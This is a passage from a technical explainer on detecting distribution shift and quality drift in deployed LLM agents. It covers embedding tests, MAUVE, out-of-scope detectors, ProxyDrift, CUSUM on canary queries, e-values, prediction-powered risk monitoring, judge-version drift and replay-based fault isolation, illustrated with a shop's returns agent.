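The false-alarm rate of 0.3% is well below the expected 5%, probably because each live window's score was an average of 20 comparisons, which varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. A threshold based on similar averages would be lower and should detect more of the 5% groups. However, the normal windows all came from the same pool of past queries, so the test included no ordinary week-to-week changes that could cause false alarms.

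Computing MMD also becomes slow for large windows, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of requests. Zakharov and colleagues propose a cheaper test. It pools both samples, finds the k nearest neighbours of each reference request and counts how many are reference requests too. If nothing has changed, the expected count is

k × n₁(n₁ − 1) / (n − 1)

where n₁ is the number of reference requests and n the size of the pool. For 500 reference requests, 1,500 live ones and k = 1, it is about 125. A much higher count means that old and new requests occupy different regions. But a small, distant group hardly affects the count, because its members aren't the nearest neighbour of any reference request. If 5% of the live requests form such a group, the expected count only rises to about 130, well within normal variation. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data,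 machine-written text and signs of fabrication in model outputs, but not on user requests.

### Training a classifier to tell old from new

Another approach is to train a classifier on half of the requests to tell reference requests from those in the live window, then test it on the other half. With equal numbers of both, guessing is right 50% of the time. Higher accuracy on the held-out half means the two samples differ, and an operator can see what is new by reading the live requests that the classifier identifies most confidently.

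Even a serious shift may raise the classifier's accuracy only slightly. For the move from 95/5 to 70/30, the best classifier that uses only language guesses "live" for Portuguese and "reference" for English. It correctly labels 30% of the live requests and 95% of the reference ones, or 62.5% overall, even though this shift doubled the wrong answers in the earlier example. If 5% of live requests come from an entirely new group and the rest are unchanged, the best possible accuracy is 52.5%, which takes about 1,100 held-out requests to become statistically significant.

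An accuracy near 50% may also mean the classifier is poor. In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 100 requests from people and 100 synthetic ones, and asked it to label each as human or synthetic. It was right 54% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. When the prompt listed typical signs of synthetic text, accuracy on the same 200 requests was 65%, too high to be chance.

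The opposite error occurs when the classifier relies on an irrelevant difference between the samples, so both need the same preparation. If the shop's staff replaced customers' names with `[NAME]` in the reference set but the live requests still contain names, a classifier may reach nearly 100% accuracy even if the customers have not changed.

### Comparing whole collections with MAUVE

MAUVE, the score that Seegmiller and Preum used to compare prompts across times and places, combines embeddings with categories. It embeds both collections, groups the vectors into clusters and calculates each collection's share of every cluster. If p and q are these shares, the method mixes them as r = λp + (1 − λ)q and calculates the point

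( exp(−c · KL(q‖r)), exp(−c · KL(p‖r)) )

where c is a scaling constant. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points trace a curve, and MAUVE is the area under it.

Seegmiller and Preum compared MAUVE with three other measures, using samples of 1,000 prompts from each side of a comparison. MAUVE separated real shifts from random splits most clearly, with an average score 0.35 lower between user groups than between random splits. The gap was 0.08 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and 0.03 for a score of how well one collection represents the other. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, stayed near its random baseline, perhaps because the models had seen so many kinds of text in training.

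A MAUVE score depends on the embedding model, the clusters and the sample size, so the shop should first split its own reference set at random and score the halves against each other to see what a match looks like. MAUVE also misses changes within a cluster. If questions about kettles and toasters fall in the same cluster, a faulty batch of toasters could lead to toaster questions replacing half the kettle questions without changing the score.

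Comparing embeddings can't detect changes that the embedding model doesn't capture. If customers start writing amounts as "1.299" instead of "1,299", the vectors may barely move, but the agent may still issue wrong refunds. Requests from a new market also look like those from the old one if customers use the same language, have the same problems and don't mention their country.

### Checking single requests

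A window measure can say that this week's requests differ from the tested ones, but the agent has to decide about Maria's request when it arrives. The simplest check is the distance to the nearest request in the reference set:

D(x) = min over r of [1 − cos(x, r)]

To set a threshold, the operator calculates the same distance for each reference request, excluding the request itself from the comparison, and takes the value that 1% of these distances exceed. With 500 requests, the threshold depends on only the five largest distances, so a larger sample is better. If a live request's distance is above the threshold, the agent can pass the request to a person or ask the customer to explain it.

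Counting these flags over a window of requests can also reveal a change in a small group. In 1,500 ordinary requests, about 15 should exceed the threshold. If 2% of customers start asking about customs charges and the check flags 90% of those questions, the count rises to about 42, far more than chance would explain.

Distance to the reference set shows whether the shop has tested something similar, not whether the help centre can answer it. The shop may have never tested a question about descaling an espresso machine and still have a good article on it. Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, therefore compare questions with the documents:

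1. The system embeds all documents and uses principal component analysis to find the 200 directions in which their vectors vary most.
2. It keeps a smaller number of these directions. They are either those with the most variation or those that best separate sample questions within the documents' scope from questions outside it.
3. It projects each new question onto the chosen directions, which reduces a vector of 768 numbers to between 4 and about 140.
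4. It classifies the question by the labels of nearby sample questions, or with a small trained model.

The researchers tested versions of this detector on 16 subject areas, using questions from other areas as out-of-scope examples. They also tried hostile questions about Covid-19 vaccines, some from a language model and others that users of the 4chan forum had sent to a real vaccine chatbot. The table gives the share that each method classified correctly:

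| Method | Covid-19, other subjects | MS MARCO, other subjects | Covid-19, generated attacks | Covid-19, 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection, nearby questions | 98.5% | 87.6% | 93.7% | 76.1% |
| Projection, support vector machine | 97.6% | 93.5% | 89.3% | 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbours, full vectors | 97.6% | 93.5% | 74.3% | 70.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance, full vectors | 99.0% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 76.1% |

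Mahalanobis distance measures how far a vector lies from the average in-scope question, allowing for how much such questions normally vary. It needs no projection and is about as accurate as the better projected detector, so projection doesn't clearly improve accuracy. The main advantage of projection is that an engineer can interpret the directions. For example, one direction separated questions about who may be vaccinated.

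Real hostile questions were much harder for the detectors to classify than questions from unrelated subjects. Three detectors not shown in the table had the same accuracy on the 4chan sample, 76.6%, possibly because they rejected every question and 76.6% of the sample was out of scope. If so, the best detector, at 77.1%, was hardly better than one that rejects everything.

In a separate test, the researchers compared a projected detector with GPT-4o, which they prompted to judge whether a question was in scope. The test used 150 in-scope questions about Covid-19 and 150 questions from 4chan.

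| | Projected detector | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope questions accepted | 134 of 150 | 126 of 150 |
| Out-of-scope questions caught | 48 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| All correct decisions | 182 of 300 | 215 of 300 |
| Time per question | 26 microseconds | 3.2 seconds |

The detector is far faster, because retrieval has already produced the question's embedding, but it let through two-thirds of the out-of-scope questions. The researchers trained it on generated attacks, which may be too different from real ones. GPT-4o is an old model, so a current one might catch more. An operator could run the fast detector on every request and send uncertain cases to a language model, though that won't catch out-of-scope questions that the detector confidently accepts.

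Human raters judged answers to out-of-scope questions as less relevant (4.37 out of 5, compared with 4.71) but about equally correct. The typical failure in this test was therefore a true statement that didn't answer the question. All the experiments were in English. Any distance-based check also has difficulty with questions that are close to the documents but can't be answered from them. For example, "How long can I return a broken kettle in Chile?" lies near every article on returns, even if none covers Chile.

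### ProxyDrift, a deployed system

Some companies can't compare requests directly because their staff aren't allowed to read or store them. Levit and colleagues at Microsoft built ProxyDrift for an assistant in the company's office software, which has hundreds of millions of users. It replaces each request with 21 descriptors. A language model assigns 17 of them, including the user's intent, tone and subject, and the kind of document the user wants. Software measures the other four directly: language, length in words, length in characters, and types of file attached.

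The language model runs inside the protected environment, and only the descriptors leave it. If its output doesn't fit the required format, the system lists the errors and prompts the model again, up to ten times. A daily job then counts how often each value, and each pair of values, occurs.

For each descriptor, ProxyDrift calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance d between live requests and the test set. To correct for chance, it shuffles the test set's shares among the categories 50,000 times and averages the resulting distances. The alignment score is

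a = max(0, 1 − d / average shuffled d)

An alignment score of 1 means the live requests and the test set have identical shares in each category, and 0 means they match no better than if the test set's shares were randomly shuffled among the categories. Suppose live requests are 70% English and 30% Portuguese, while the test set is 95% English and 5% Portuguese. The distance between them is 0.29. Swapping the test set's two shares gives a distance of 0.61, so the average over the two possible orderings is 0.45 and the alignment score is 1 − 0.29/0.45, or about 0.35.

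This correction can mislead when the test set is divided equally among the categories, because shuffling then changes nothing and the average shuffled distance equals the real one. A test set split evenly between two languages would score 0 against live requests split 52% to 48%, although the two splits are almost the same. An operator who balances a test set shouldn't rely on this score alone.

Some descriptors overlap. The number of words in a request, for example, nearly determines the number of characters. If every descriptor counted fully, a change in length would count twice. ProxyDrift handles them in order of importance and variety, and gives descriptor i the discount

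gᵢ = max(0, 1 − 0.8 Σ MI(i, j) / Hᵢ)

The sum covers the descriptors already processed. Hᵢ is the entropy of descriptor i, a measure of how varied its values are, and MI(i, j) is the part of that variety that descriptor j already explains. If the character count explains 90% of the word count, the word count keeps 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 28% of its weight. The overall score is

A = Σ gᵢwᵢaᵢ / Σ gᵢwᵢ

where experts choose the weights wᵢ. They give intent more weight than formality, for instance, because a change in what users want should affect quality more than a change in style.

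ProxyDrift also creates new test requests to match the live ones. It links the descriptors in a tree, choosing the links with the most mutual information. It draws a value for the descriptor at the root, then draws each of the others based on the value of its parent in the tree. Drawing each descriptor separately would produce implausible combinations, such as a legal document in a casual tone. Where the data on a combination are sparse, the system relies more on the overall frequencies. A language model then writes a request to fit each set of descriptors.

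Levit and colleagues compared three test sets for creating Excel files with a week of live requests from April 2026:

| Test set | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| Existing set, assembled by hand | 0.284 |
| Synthetic, each descriptor drawn separately | 0.897 |
| Synthetic, descriptors drawn from the tree | 0.917 |

The two high scores are partly circular, because the synthetic sets were drawn from the same frequencies that the score compares them with. The tree's advantage is also small because the score compares one descriptor at a time and doesn't directly measure how realistic the combinations are.

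The low score for the old set is more informative. A language model rated the assistant's accuracy from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the synthetic one. The researchers conclude that the old set made the assistant look better than it was. That is plausible, but the comparison has no accuracy score for real requests, so the synthetic requests may instead be too hard.

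A further test turned the descriptors into text and classified that text to see whether the results matched the original descriptors. On a distance scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.282 with the original list. The researchers then merged values that the language model confused, removed weak descriptors and rewrote definitions, which reduced the error to 0.158. Rare emotions such as curiosity were still often classified as "neutral".

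The researchers also found that seven of the 21 descriptors, including intent, subject, tone and word count, consistently predicted users' ratings in a sample of 5,293 rated interactions. Requests that expressed frustration got a thumbs-down 93% of the time. The paper gives conflicting figures for the share of positive ratings in this sample, 70.5% in one place and 27% in another, so the exact rates are doubtful.

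For questions about existing Excel files, the team added descriptors for features such as formulas and filters. Questions that needed these features had somewhat more negative ratings, though none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. Inspection then showed that the software had dropped formulas and filter settings when it converted a workbook to text. After a fix, the answers became satisfactory for three of five sampled formula failures and two of five filter failures.

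All of this evidence comes from ProxyDrift's own developer, and outsiders can't check the data. The main experiment also compares a test set with one week of traffic, so it shows a mismatch rather than a change over time. The fixed list can also miss some shifts, because it names nine languages and puts all others under "Other". If Polish users replaced Vietnamese ones, the language descriptor wouldn't change.

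### Traps in measuring shift

With enough requests, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% men and 50% women, and later 50.5% and 49.5%. With 100,000 customers, the p-value is 0.15%, so a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change. They recommend an effect size that doesn't depend on the number of customers:

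γ = |p − q| / √(q(1 − q))

Here it is 0.01, far below the practical threshold of 0.1 they suggest for the weighted average over all categories. When the Portuguese share rises from 5% to 30%, it is 1.15.

Testing many descriptors at once makes a false alarm more likely. If 21 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 21 keeps the overall rate at about 5%, but a real change in one descriptor must then be larger to be detected. Overlapping descriptors produce fewer independent false alarms, but several can occur at once and look like strong confirmation of a real change.

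A single combined score avoids this problem but can hide a real change. Suppose 20 of 21 equally weighted descriptors have perfect alignment, and the last one, language, scores 0.35 as in the example above. The average is still 0.97, well within the range that ProxyDrift labels "good". ProxyDrift also shows each descriptor's score, and an operator has to check those too.

Averages over requests can also hide changes that cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a case where two groups of borrower attributes shift but the average predicted risk stays the same. In the shop, Spanish customers might send shorter messages while software assistants send longer ones, leaving the average length unchanged. Measuring new customers, each country and each type of sender separately would reveal this. Another option is to report the largest relative change in any category, but that measure reacts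 strongly to categories with only a few requests.

Seasonal changes can look like lasting ones. If returns make up 15% of the reference set but 35% of requests in January, the PSI for returns against everything else is 0.22. Comparing this January with last January shows whether the rise is unusual, but not whether the agent can handle it, because a reference set from October may contain too few returns to give a reliable accuracy estimate for the January mix. Requests also vary by hour and day, so a window should cover whole weeks where possible. A window of 1,500 requests from one Sunday evening may differ from the reference set just because different people write at that hour.

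Upgrading the embedding model can cause a false alarm on its own. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) points out that tests on the same samples can give different results depending on how a model represents them. If the shop's monitor compares new vectors from the production embedding model with stored ones, an upgrade shifts the vectors of all live requests. In the earlier example of a 90-degree rotation, a classifier might separate old vectors from new ones perfectly even if customers sent the same messages as before.

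To avoid this, the shop can keep the text of its reference set, embed both samples again with the new model and recalculate the threshold. If it isn't allowed to keep the text, it needs a separate embedding model for monitoring that stays fixed when the production model changes. That model should cover the languages the shop expects. A model trained on English may place all Spanish requests close together, so the shop would detect the arrival of Spanish customers but miss a later change in their questions.

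ProxyDrift's descriptors are open to the same error, because a new language model could assign different descriptors to identical requests. Before switching models, the operator can run both on the same sample of requests and measure how much each descriptor's share changes. A later shift of that size may come from the new model instead of the users.

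## Deciding when a shift should raise an alarm

Live requests can differ from the tested ones without the agent giving more wrong answers. In the earlier January example, returns rose from 15% to 35% of the shop's requests. If the agent is right on 92% of questions both about returns and about everything else, its accuracy stays the same. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives a simulated example in which the more common of two classes falls from 70% of cases to 30%, and a model that separates the classes well before the change still does so afterwards.

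Accuracy can also fall while the requests stay the same. Suppose the `delivered` field in the order record holds the date Maria received her kettle, 2 September. After an update, it holds the date the parcel left the warehouse, 29 August. The field keeps its name and type, and customers send the same messages, but the agent now tells Maria that she has until 28 October, which is four days too early.

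Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore base the alarm on risk, which for an agent can simply be the share of wrong answers. The alarm should sound only if

R_live > R_reference + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator will tolerate. The shop's agent got 8.4% of the reference set wrong, so with a tolerance of five points, the limit is 13.4%. Checking this takes some live requests with known right answers.

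### Alarm times, false alarms and delays

Xie treats monitoring as a change-point problem. The monitor receives a series of scores Z₁, Z₂ and so on, such as the number of canary queries that fail each day. The scores follow one distribution until an unknown time κ and another one afterwards. The monitor combines them into a statistic W_t and raises an alarm at the time

τ = min{t : W_t > b}

If a shift occurs at time κ, an alarm before κ is a false alarm, and an alarm at a later time τ has a detection delay of τ − κ. A higher threshold b gives fewer false alarms but longer delays, so an operator has to balance the two.

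An ordinary 5% test keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% only if the operator runs it once. If nothing changes and the shop runs an independent test every day, the chance of at least one false alarm in n days is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 79% after 30 days, 99% after 90 and practically 100% after a year. Tests on overlapping data are not independent, so false alarms accumulate more slowly, but they can still be very common. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, repeated a 5% test on a rolling window after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another.

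Dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which corrects for testing many descriptors, works here only if the shop decides in advance how long to monitor.

### CUSUM on canary queries

CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations that would not be convincing on their own. Its recursion is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − k), with S₀ = 0

Here x_t is the latest score and k is a value between the score's normal level and the level the operator wants to detect. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

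Suppose the shop sends 20 canary queries through its agent every day. About one fails even when nothing is wrong, because the model words its searches slightly differently each time. The shop wants to detect a rise to three failures, so it sets k = 2 and h = 3. On the morning of day 5, a rebuild damages part of the index.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
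| Failed canaries | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| S_t | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The alarm sounds on day 8, the fourth day of the fault. The three failures on day 3 have no lasting effect because the sum returns to zero the next day.

If each canary independently fails 5% of the time, these settings give a false alarm about once in 790 days. When the failure rate rises to 15%, an alarm takes 4.4 days on average. Sounding an alarm whenever five canaries fail on the same day is simpler, but it gives a false alarm every 390 days and takes 5.9 days on average to detect the same rise.

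CUSUM on the total can still miss a narrow fault. If one passage becomes unreachable, its canary fails every day, but the average total rises only from 1 to 1.95, which is below k. The shop should also raise an alarm when the same canary fails several days in a row.

### Tests that stay valid under continuous checking

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. An operator can therefore check it after every request and stop at any time.

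Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper bound U on the error rate in the reference set and a lower bound L_t on the live error rate, which they update as new labels arrive. The alarm sounds when

L_t > U + ε

If the bounds fail with probabilities of at most δ_S and δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. The live requests don't have to follow a single distribution, so the guarantee also covers gradual drift.

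A small reference set makes this test less sensitive. The shop's agent got 42 of 500 requests wrong. With δ_S = 0.05, a simple bound called Hoeffding's inequality gives U = 13.9%, so the alarm can't sound until L_t exceeds 18.9%. An exact binomial bound gives a U of about 11%, which lowers the threshold to about 16%.

For gradual drift, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period of good results can hide a new fault. If the agent gets 8% of the first 2,000 labelled requests wrong and 20% of all later ones, the average takes another 2,000 requests to reach 14%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test does. This limits how often false alarms occur on average, but not the chance that one ever occurs.

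E-values offer another way to check continuously. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. The monitor multiplies successive e-values. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α (Ville's inequality).

For a normal error rate of 8%, one possible e-value is

e_t = 1 + 2(x_t − 0.08)

where x_t is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each wrong answer multiplies the product by 2.84, and each right one by 0.84. At an error rate of 8%, the average is exactly 1. If the rate rises to 20%, the product grows and, starting from 1, takes roughly 50 labelled requests to reach 20, the alarm threshold for α = 5%. During a long quiet period, however, the product shrinks towards zero and has to recover before it can raise an alarm. CUSUM avoids this by never letting its sum fall below zero, but it will eventually raise a false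 alarm.

Small increases in error take longer to detect with any of these methods. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of one detector built from confidence sequences depends inversely on the size of the increase.

### Estimating harm with few labels

Human reviewers can check only a small share of live answers. A language model can judge many more, but its mistakes would bias the estimated error rate. Prediction-powered risk monitoring uses both. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, estimate the risk at each step as

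R̂ = (η/N) Σ ℓ̃ⱼ + (1/n) Σ (ℓᵢ − η ℓ̃ᵢ)

The first sum covers N answers that only the automatic judge has checked, and the second covers n answers that people have checked too. ℓ is 1 if a person finds the answer wrong, ℓ̃ is 1 if the automatic judge does, and η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge marks 12% of 1,000 answers as wrong. In a separate random sample of 100 answers, the shop's staff mark 15 as wrong and the judge marks 11. With η = 1, the estimate is 12% + 15% − 11% = 16%. If the judge missed five of the staff's 15 and marked one correct answer as wrong, the estimate has a standard error of about 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 points using the staff's labels alone.

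The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is poor, because the human sample corrects the judge's average error. A poor judge only makes the estimate less precise. Zhang and colleagues put these estimates into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and prove the same limit of δ_S + δ_T on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The human sample must be drawn at random from current requests, so a company can't use only answers that customers complained about. The operator can adjust η as monitoring continues, but only using earlier data.

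To test the method, Zhang and colleagues monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model, on questions from five public benchmarks. Each step provided one human-labelled question and 15 unlabelled ones. From step 200, they added harder questions, which a larger model had also failed to answer. In an image-classification experiment, they added noise to pictures instead.

| | Questions | Images |
|---|---|---|
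| True average risk passes the limit | Step 280 | Step 600 |
| Alarm with automatic judgments and human labels | About 500 | About 760 |
| Alarm with human labels only | About 530 | About 800 |

In the image experiment, a third method that used no labels from the live stream never raised an alarm. For the questions, automatic judgments shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 220. The alarm came sooner with a better judge, at step 450 on average for GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 for a small Qwen model.

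The improvement is modest, and the shift was simulated. The default settings allow a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a monitor with a stricter limit would take longer to raise an alarm. At this rate, the shop would have to label several hundred answers before the monitor raised one, which could take weeks.

Some methods use no live labels. The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks how often production data exceed a threshold and raises an alarm when that rate rises significantly. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees of such methods depend on hard-to-verify assumptions about how well calibrated the deployed model is.

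### SHIFT-JEV, a combination of detectors

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitors language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which team should receive a support ticket. For every decision, it records the model's uncertainty, including the probability of the most likely option and the gap between the top two. It also measures how far the request's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in a reference set. A separate model combines several signals, but not this distance, into a risk score for the decision.

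CUSUM then looks for lasting changes in these signals. A windowed Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares recent risk scores with reference scores by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Finally, a chi-squared test looks for changes in how often the model chooses each option:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a window of 50 tickets normally contains 20 about delivery, 20 about returns and 10 about faults, but the latest contains 10, 20 and 20. Then χ² = 100/20 + 0 + 100/10 = 15.

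This test can detect label shift without the right answers. Under label shift, the model's error rates for each type of ticket should stay the same, so a change in how often it assigns each label reflects a change in the true frequencies. An operator can also estimate those frequencies. Suppose the model correctly labels 90% of fault tickets and mislabels 5% of other tickets as faults. If it labels 39% of all tickets as faults, the true share is (0.39 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 40%.

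Saeed and colleagues used 200 simulated streams without a shift to set each threshold so that at most 5% of them raised a false alarm. They then tested streams of 200 ordinary requests followed by 200 from a changed environment, with 50 streams per environment. The table gives detection rates for two models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, when every later request came from the changed environment:

| Detector | New subject area | Requests that no option covers | Label shift | Changed option list | False alarms |
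|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on uncertainty (entropy) | 6–33% | 0% | 0% | 5–9% | 4% |
| CUSUM on neighbour distance | 97–98% | 98% | 0% | 0–1% | 5–6% |
| CUSUM on risk score | 97–99% | 98–100% | 0% | 20–36% | 3–7% |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on risk score | 97–99% | 96–100% | 0% | 31–33% | 3–7% |
| Chi-squared on chosen options | 94–97% | 94–98% | 95–99% | 64–70% | 6–10% |

Only the chi-squared test detected label shift, after about 36 requests. The other detectors missed it because each request still resembled earlier ones and the model's confidence did not change. Changed option lists were harder to detect. When just half of the later requests had one, even the chi-squared test had a detection rate of only 27%.

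Some false-alarm rates were above the 5% target. The thresholds may be slightly too low, or this may be chance, since each rate comes from only 50 streams and a 10% rate means false alarms in five of them.

Detecting a shift this reliably doesn't show that the shift is harmful. Saeed and colleagues report that label shift didn't reduce accuracy, but Qwen3-4B answered 86% of the most unbalanced news set correctly, compared with 91% of the ordinary tests. The ordinary tests also included other tasks, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of the shift. The experiments involved no document search or tool calls, so an agent's operator would still need canaries and replayed tool calls.

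### Ratings, repeated questions and abstentions

An agent also produces many signals that need no labelling. The shop can count low ratings, human corrections, customers who ask the same question again within a day, and requests that the agent declines to answer. If 3% of 1,000 daily requests are normally repeated questions, a rise to 5% adds 20 repeats a day, almost four times the usual standard deviation of the daily count.

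Ratings and repeated questions measure customers' reactions, which can differ from accuracy. If the agent reads the toaster's record and so tells Maria that she has until 29 November to make her return, she may give it a good rating because the answer is better than she hoped. She may not discover the mistake until the shop refuses her return. Customers may also repeat a question because they dislike a correct answer.

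The abstention rate can be misleading too. It should rise if a renamed filter makes every search return nothing, but it may stay normal if the order server returns a plausible but wrong record. A drop in the rate may mean that the agent has become too confident. An unusual change in any of these signals is a good reason to label more answers, but weak evidence of how many are wrong.

### When the automatic judge drifts

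If a company uses a language model to judge answers, a drop in scores may come from a change in the judge instead of the agent. A new version of the judge can also raise scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared three pairs of model versions as judges of research proposals, and one new version of Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The change from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 was more serious, because the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone reading only the comments could have missed the fault.

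To separate the two causes, Li regularly gives the current judge a fixed set of answers with human labels. Changes in the agent can't affect these answers, so if the judge's scores move away from the labels, the judge has changed. An e-value test monitors that gap while another test monitors live quality. If the test on the fixed set raises an alarm before the live test, or within a specified number of requests after it, the system attributes the shift to the judge.

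In Li's main test, a stricter scoring prompt lowered the judge's scores, and the system correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The simulated product had also become worse in half of these runs, but the rule attributes the drop to the judge whenever both alarms occur close together, so the team would have to check the product again after repairing the judge. Detection also required enough fixed answers. With 200 answers and one re-scored every five requests, the system detected a real version change in all 60 runs on one dataset. With 50 answers and one re-scored every 20 requests, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

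A fixed set of examples can't reveal every loss of a judge's accuracy. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can stop agreeing with people because the cases it scores have changed. A judge that understands English return policies may misread Spanish ones, but a set of older examples in English won't show this. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system whose staff relabel about 300 recent outputs every week, with more from newly added items. They compare the judge with individual human raters and retune it if its agreement with the majority falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's.

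### Choosing a response

An early warning should usually lead to more labels, because they cost little and can show whether answers have become worse. Li's system increases the share of requests that it sends to an expensive judge as evidence accumulates:

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × min(1, W/b)

where π₀ is the normal share, W is the current product of e-values and b is the alarm threshold. If the shop normally checks 2% of answers and W is halfway to the threshold, it checks 51%. The extra labels should come mainly from the affected group, such as Spanish customers, but the shop must then weight them correctly when it estimates overall accuracy.

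If the evidence grows stronger, the agent can abstain more often while staff investigate. After an alarm, SHIFT-JEV answers only if its risk score is below a stricter limit. On general-knowledge questions, over 10% of its answers were wrong in 44% of Qwen3-0.6B streams, compared with 98% of streams for a simpler system that didn't react to alarms. On requests that often fitted none of the options, SHIFT-JEV did worse than the simpler system, exceeding 10% wrong answers in 38% of streams compared with 20%. Stricter limits work badly when the model is confidently wrong. In two unfamiliar subject areas, even Qwen3-0.6B's most confident 5% of decisions were wrong 30% to 60% of the time.

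Sending an affected group's requests to a person is safer in such cases, if the shop has enough staff. If 50 of 1,000 daily requests are from Spain, a small team may be able to answer them all while the agent keeps serving everyone else. When a fault could cause direct losses, the shop shouldn't wait for statistical proof. After one confirmed refund to the wrong customer, a person should approve every refund until the shop understands the cause.

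A rollback can undo a change that the shop made itself, such as a new index, if the old one is still up to date. It won't help if the customers have changed, and the shop can't roll back another company's order server. If that server changes, the shop can withhold the tool or repair the adapter in front of it. Because a rollback can remove a useful improvement, the shop should first run the same labelled requests through both versions, unless the harm is already serious.

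## Finding which part moved

Suppose the shop re-embeds its help centre on Monday, the order server's owner renames a field on Tuesday, and sales start in Spain on Wednesday. On Thursday, the language model's provider starts serving a newer version under the same name. By Friday, more customers are getting wrong return deadlines. Any of the four changes could be responsible, and the wrong answers look alike. If the agent tells a customer that she has 30 days instead of 60, the search may have missed the rule on damaged goods, or the model may have misread it.

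A dated list of changes doesn't help much when four of them fall within four days, and it omits any change that nobody announced. To separate the causes, the shop has to rerun the same requests with old versions of some parts and current versions of others.

### Replaying a request with one part swapped

A replay starts from a stored request and the passages and tool responses the agent received for it. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that saves the input and output each time an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. During a replay, a developer chooses which of these operations run live, and the software supplies the recorded output for the others.

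The shop could replay Maria's request in three ways:

| Runs live | Comes from the record | If the answer turns wrong, suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Passages and order record | The language model |
| Language model and search | Order record | The index |
| Language model and order tool | Passages | The order tool or its data |

The model runs live each time because it has to read what the swapped part returns. If the first two replays give Maria the right deadline and the third gives her 29 November, the fault is in the order call, and the raw response shows the toaster.

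The shop can't swap the users within one request, so it compares labelled samples of requests from before and after the Spanish launch.

A replay can test a part only if that part runs live. Chawla and Koul simulated six incidents in which a tool did something unsafe, such as issuing a refund with the order number as the amount. When every output came from the record, the test failed on both the faulty tool and the repaired one, because neither version ran. With the tool live, the test failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one in all six cases. The researchers wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so these results don't indicate how many real faults a replay would catch. They also made 192 small changes to the code of the repaired tools, and the live replays caught 51 of them. No test based on these recordings could have caught 110 of the other 141, mainly because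 each recording covers only one input, so the shop should replay hundreds of requests.

Swapping a part can also lead the agent to make calls that have no recorded response. For example, after reading different passages, the model may look up a different order. Chronicle matches responses to calls by tool name and position, and stops if the number of calls changes. It would miss a different order number in the same position, so the shop should compare the arguments too. The shop should also count requests that diverge from the recording separately instead of discarding them, because the swap may have affected those the most.

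### Tools that the shop can't rerun

Replaying a search is easy if the shop keeps both the old and new indexes. Replaying a call to the order tool is harder because the tool's owner may no longer run the old version. In that case, recorded responses are the only evidence of how it behaved.

The data behind a tool can also change. If the shop repeats Maria's call in December, the record may show that she has already returned the kettle. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that rerunning a live tool on changed data tests something different from replaying a frozen response. Calling the tool for a test customer whose orders never change can show whether the tool itself now behaves differently.

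As with probe calls, tools that change data should run only in a test environment. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) excludes such tools from its method. For software-engineering tasks, *VERSE* (2026) starts each replay from a fresh copy of the original code and reruns the agent's recorded commands. The shop could likewise restore a copy of its own database, but it can't restore another company's server.

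### When the language model changes without notice

A silent update to the language model distorts every other comparison. If the shop compares last month's recorded answers with today's replays on the new index, the difference reflects changes in both the index and the model.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes developers reporting in March 2023 that GPT-4 had begun to follow instructions differently without any announced update. It says they noticed after about a week, through forum posts. The paper cites no source for this account, and GPT-4 came out only that month, so the example is weak evidence of how long such changes go unnoticed.

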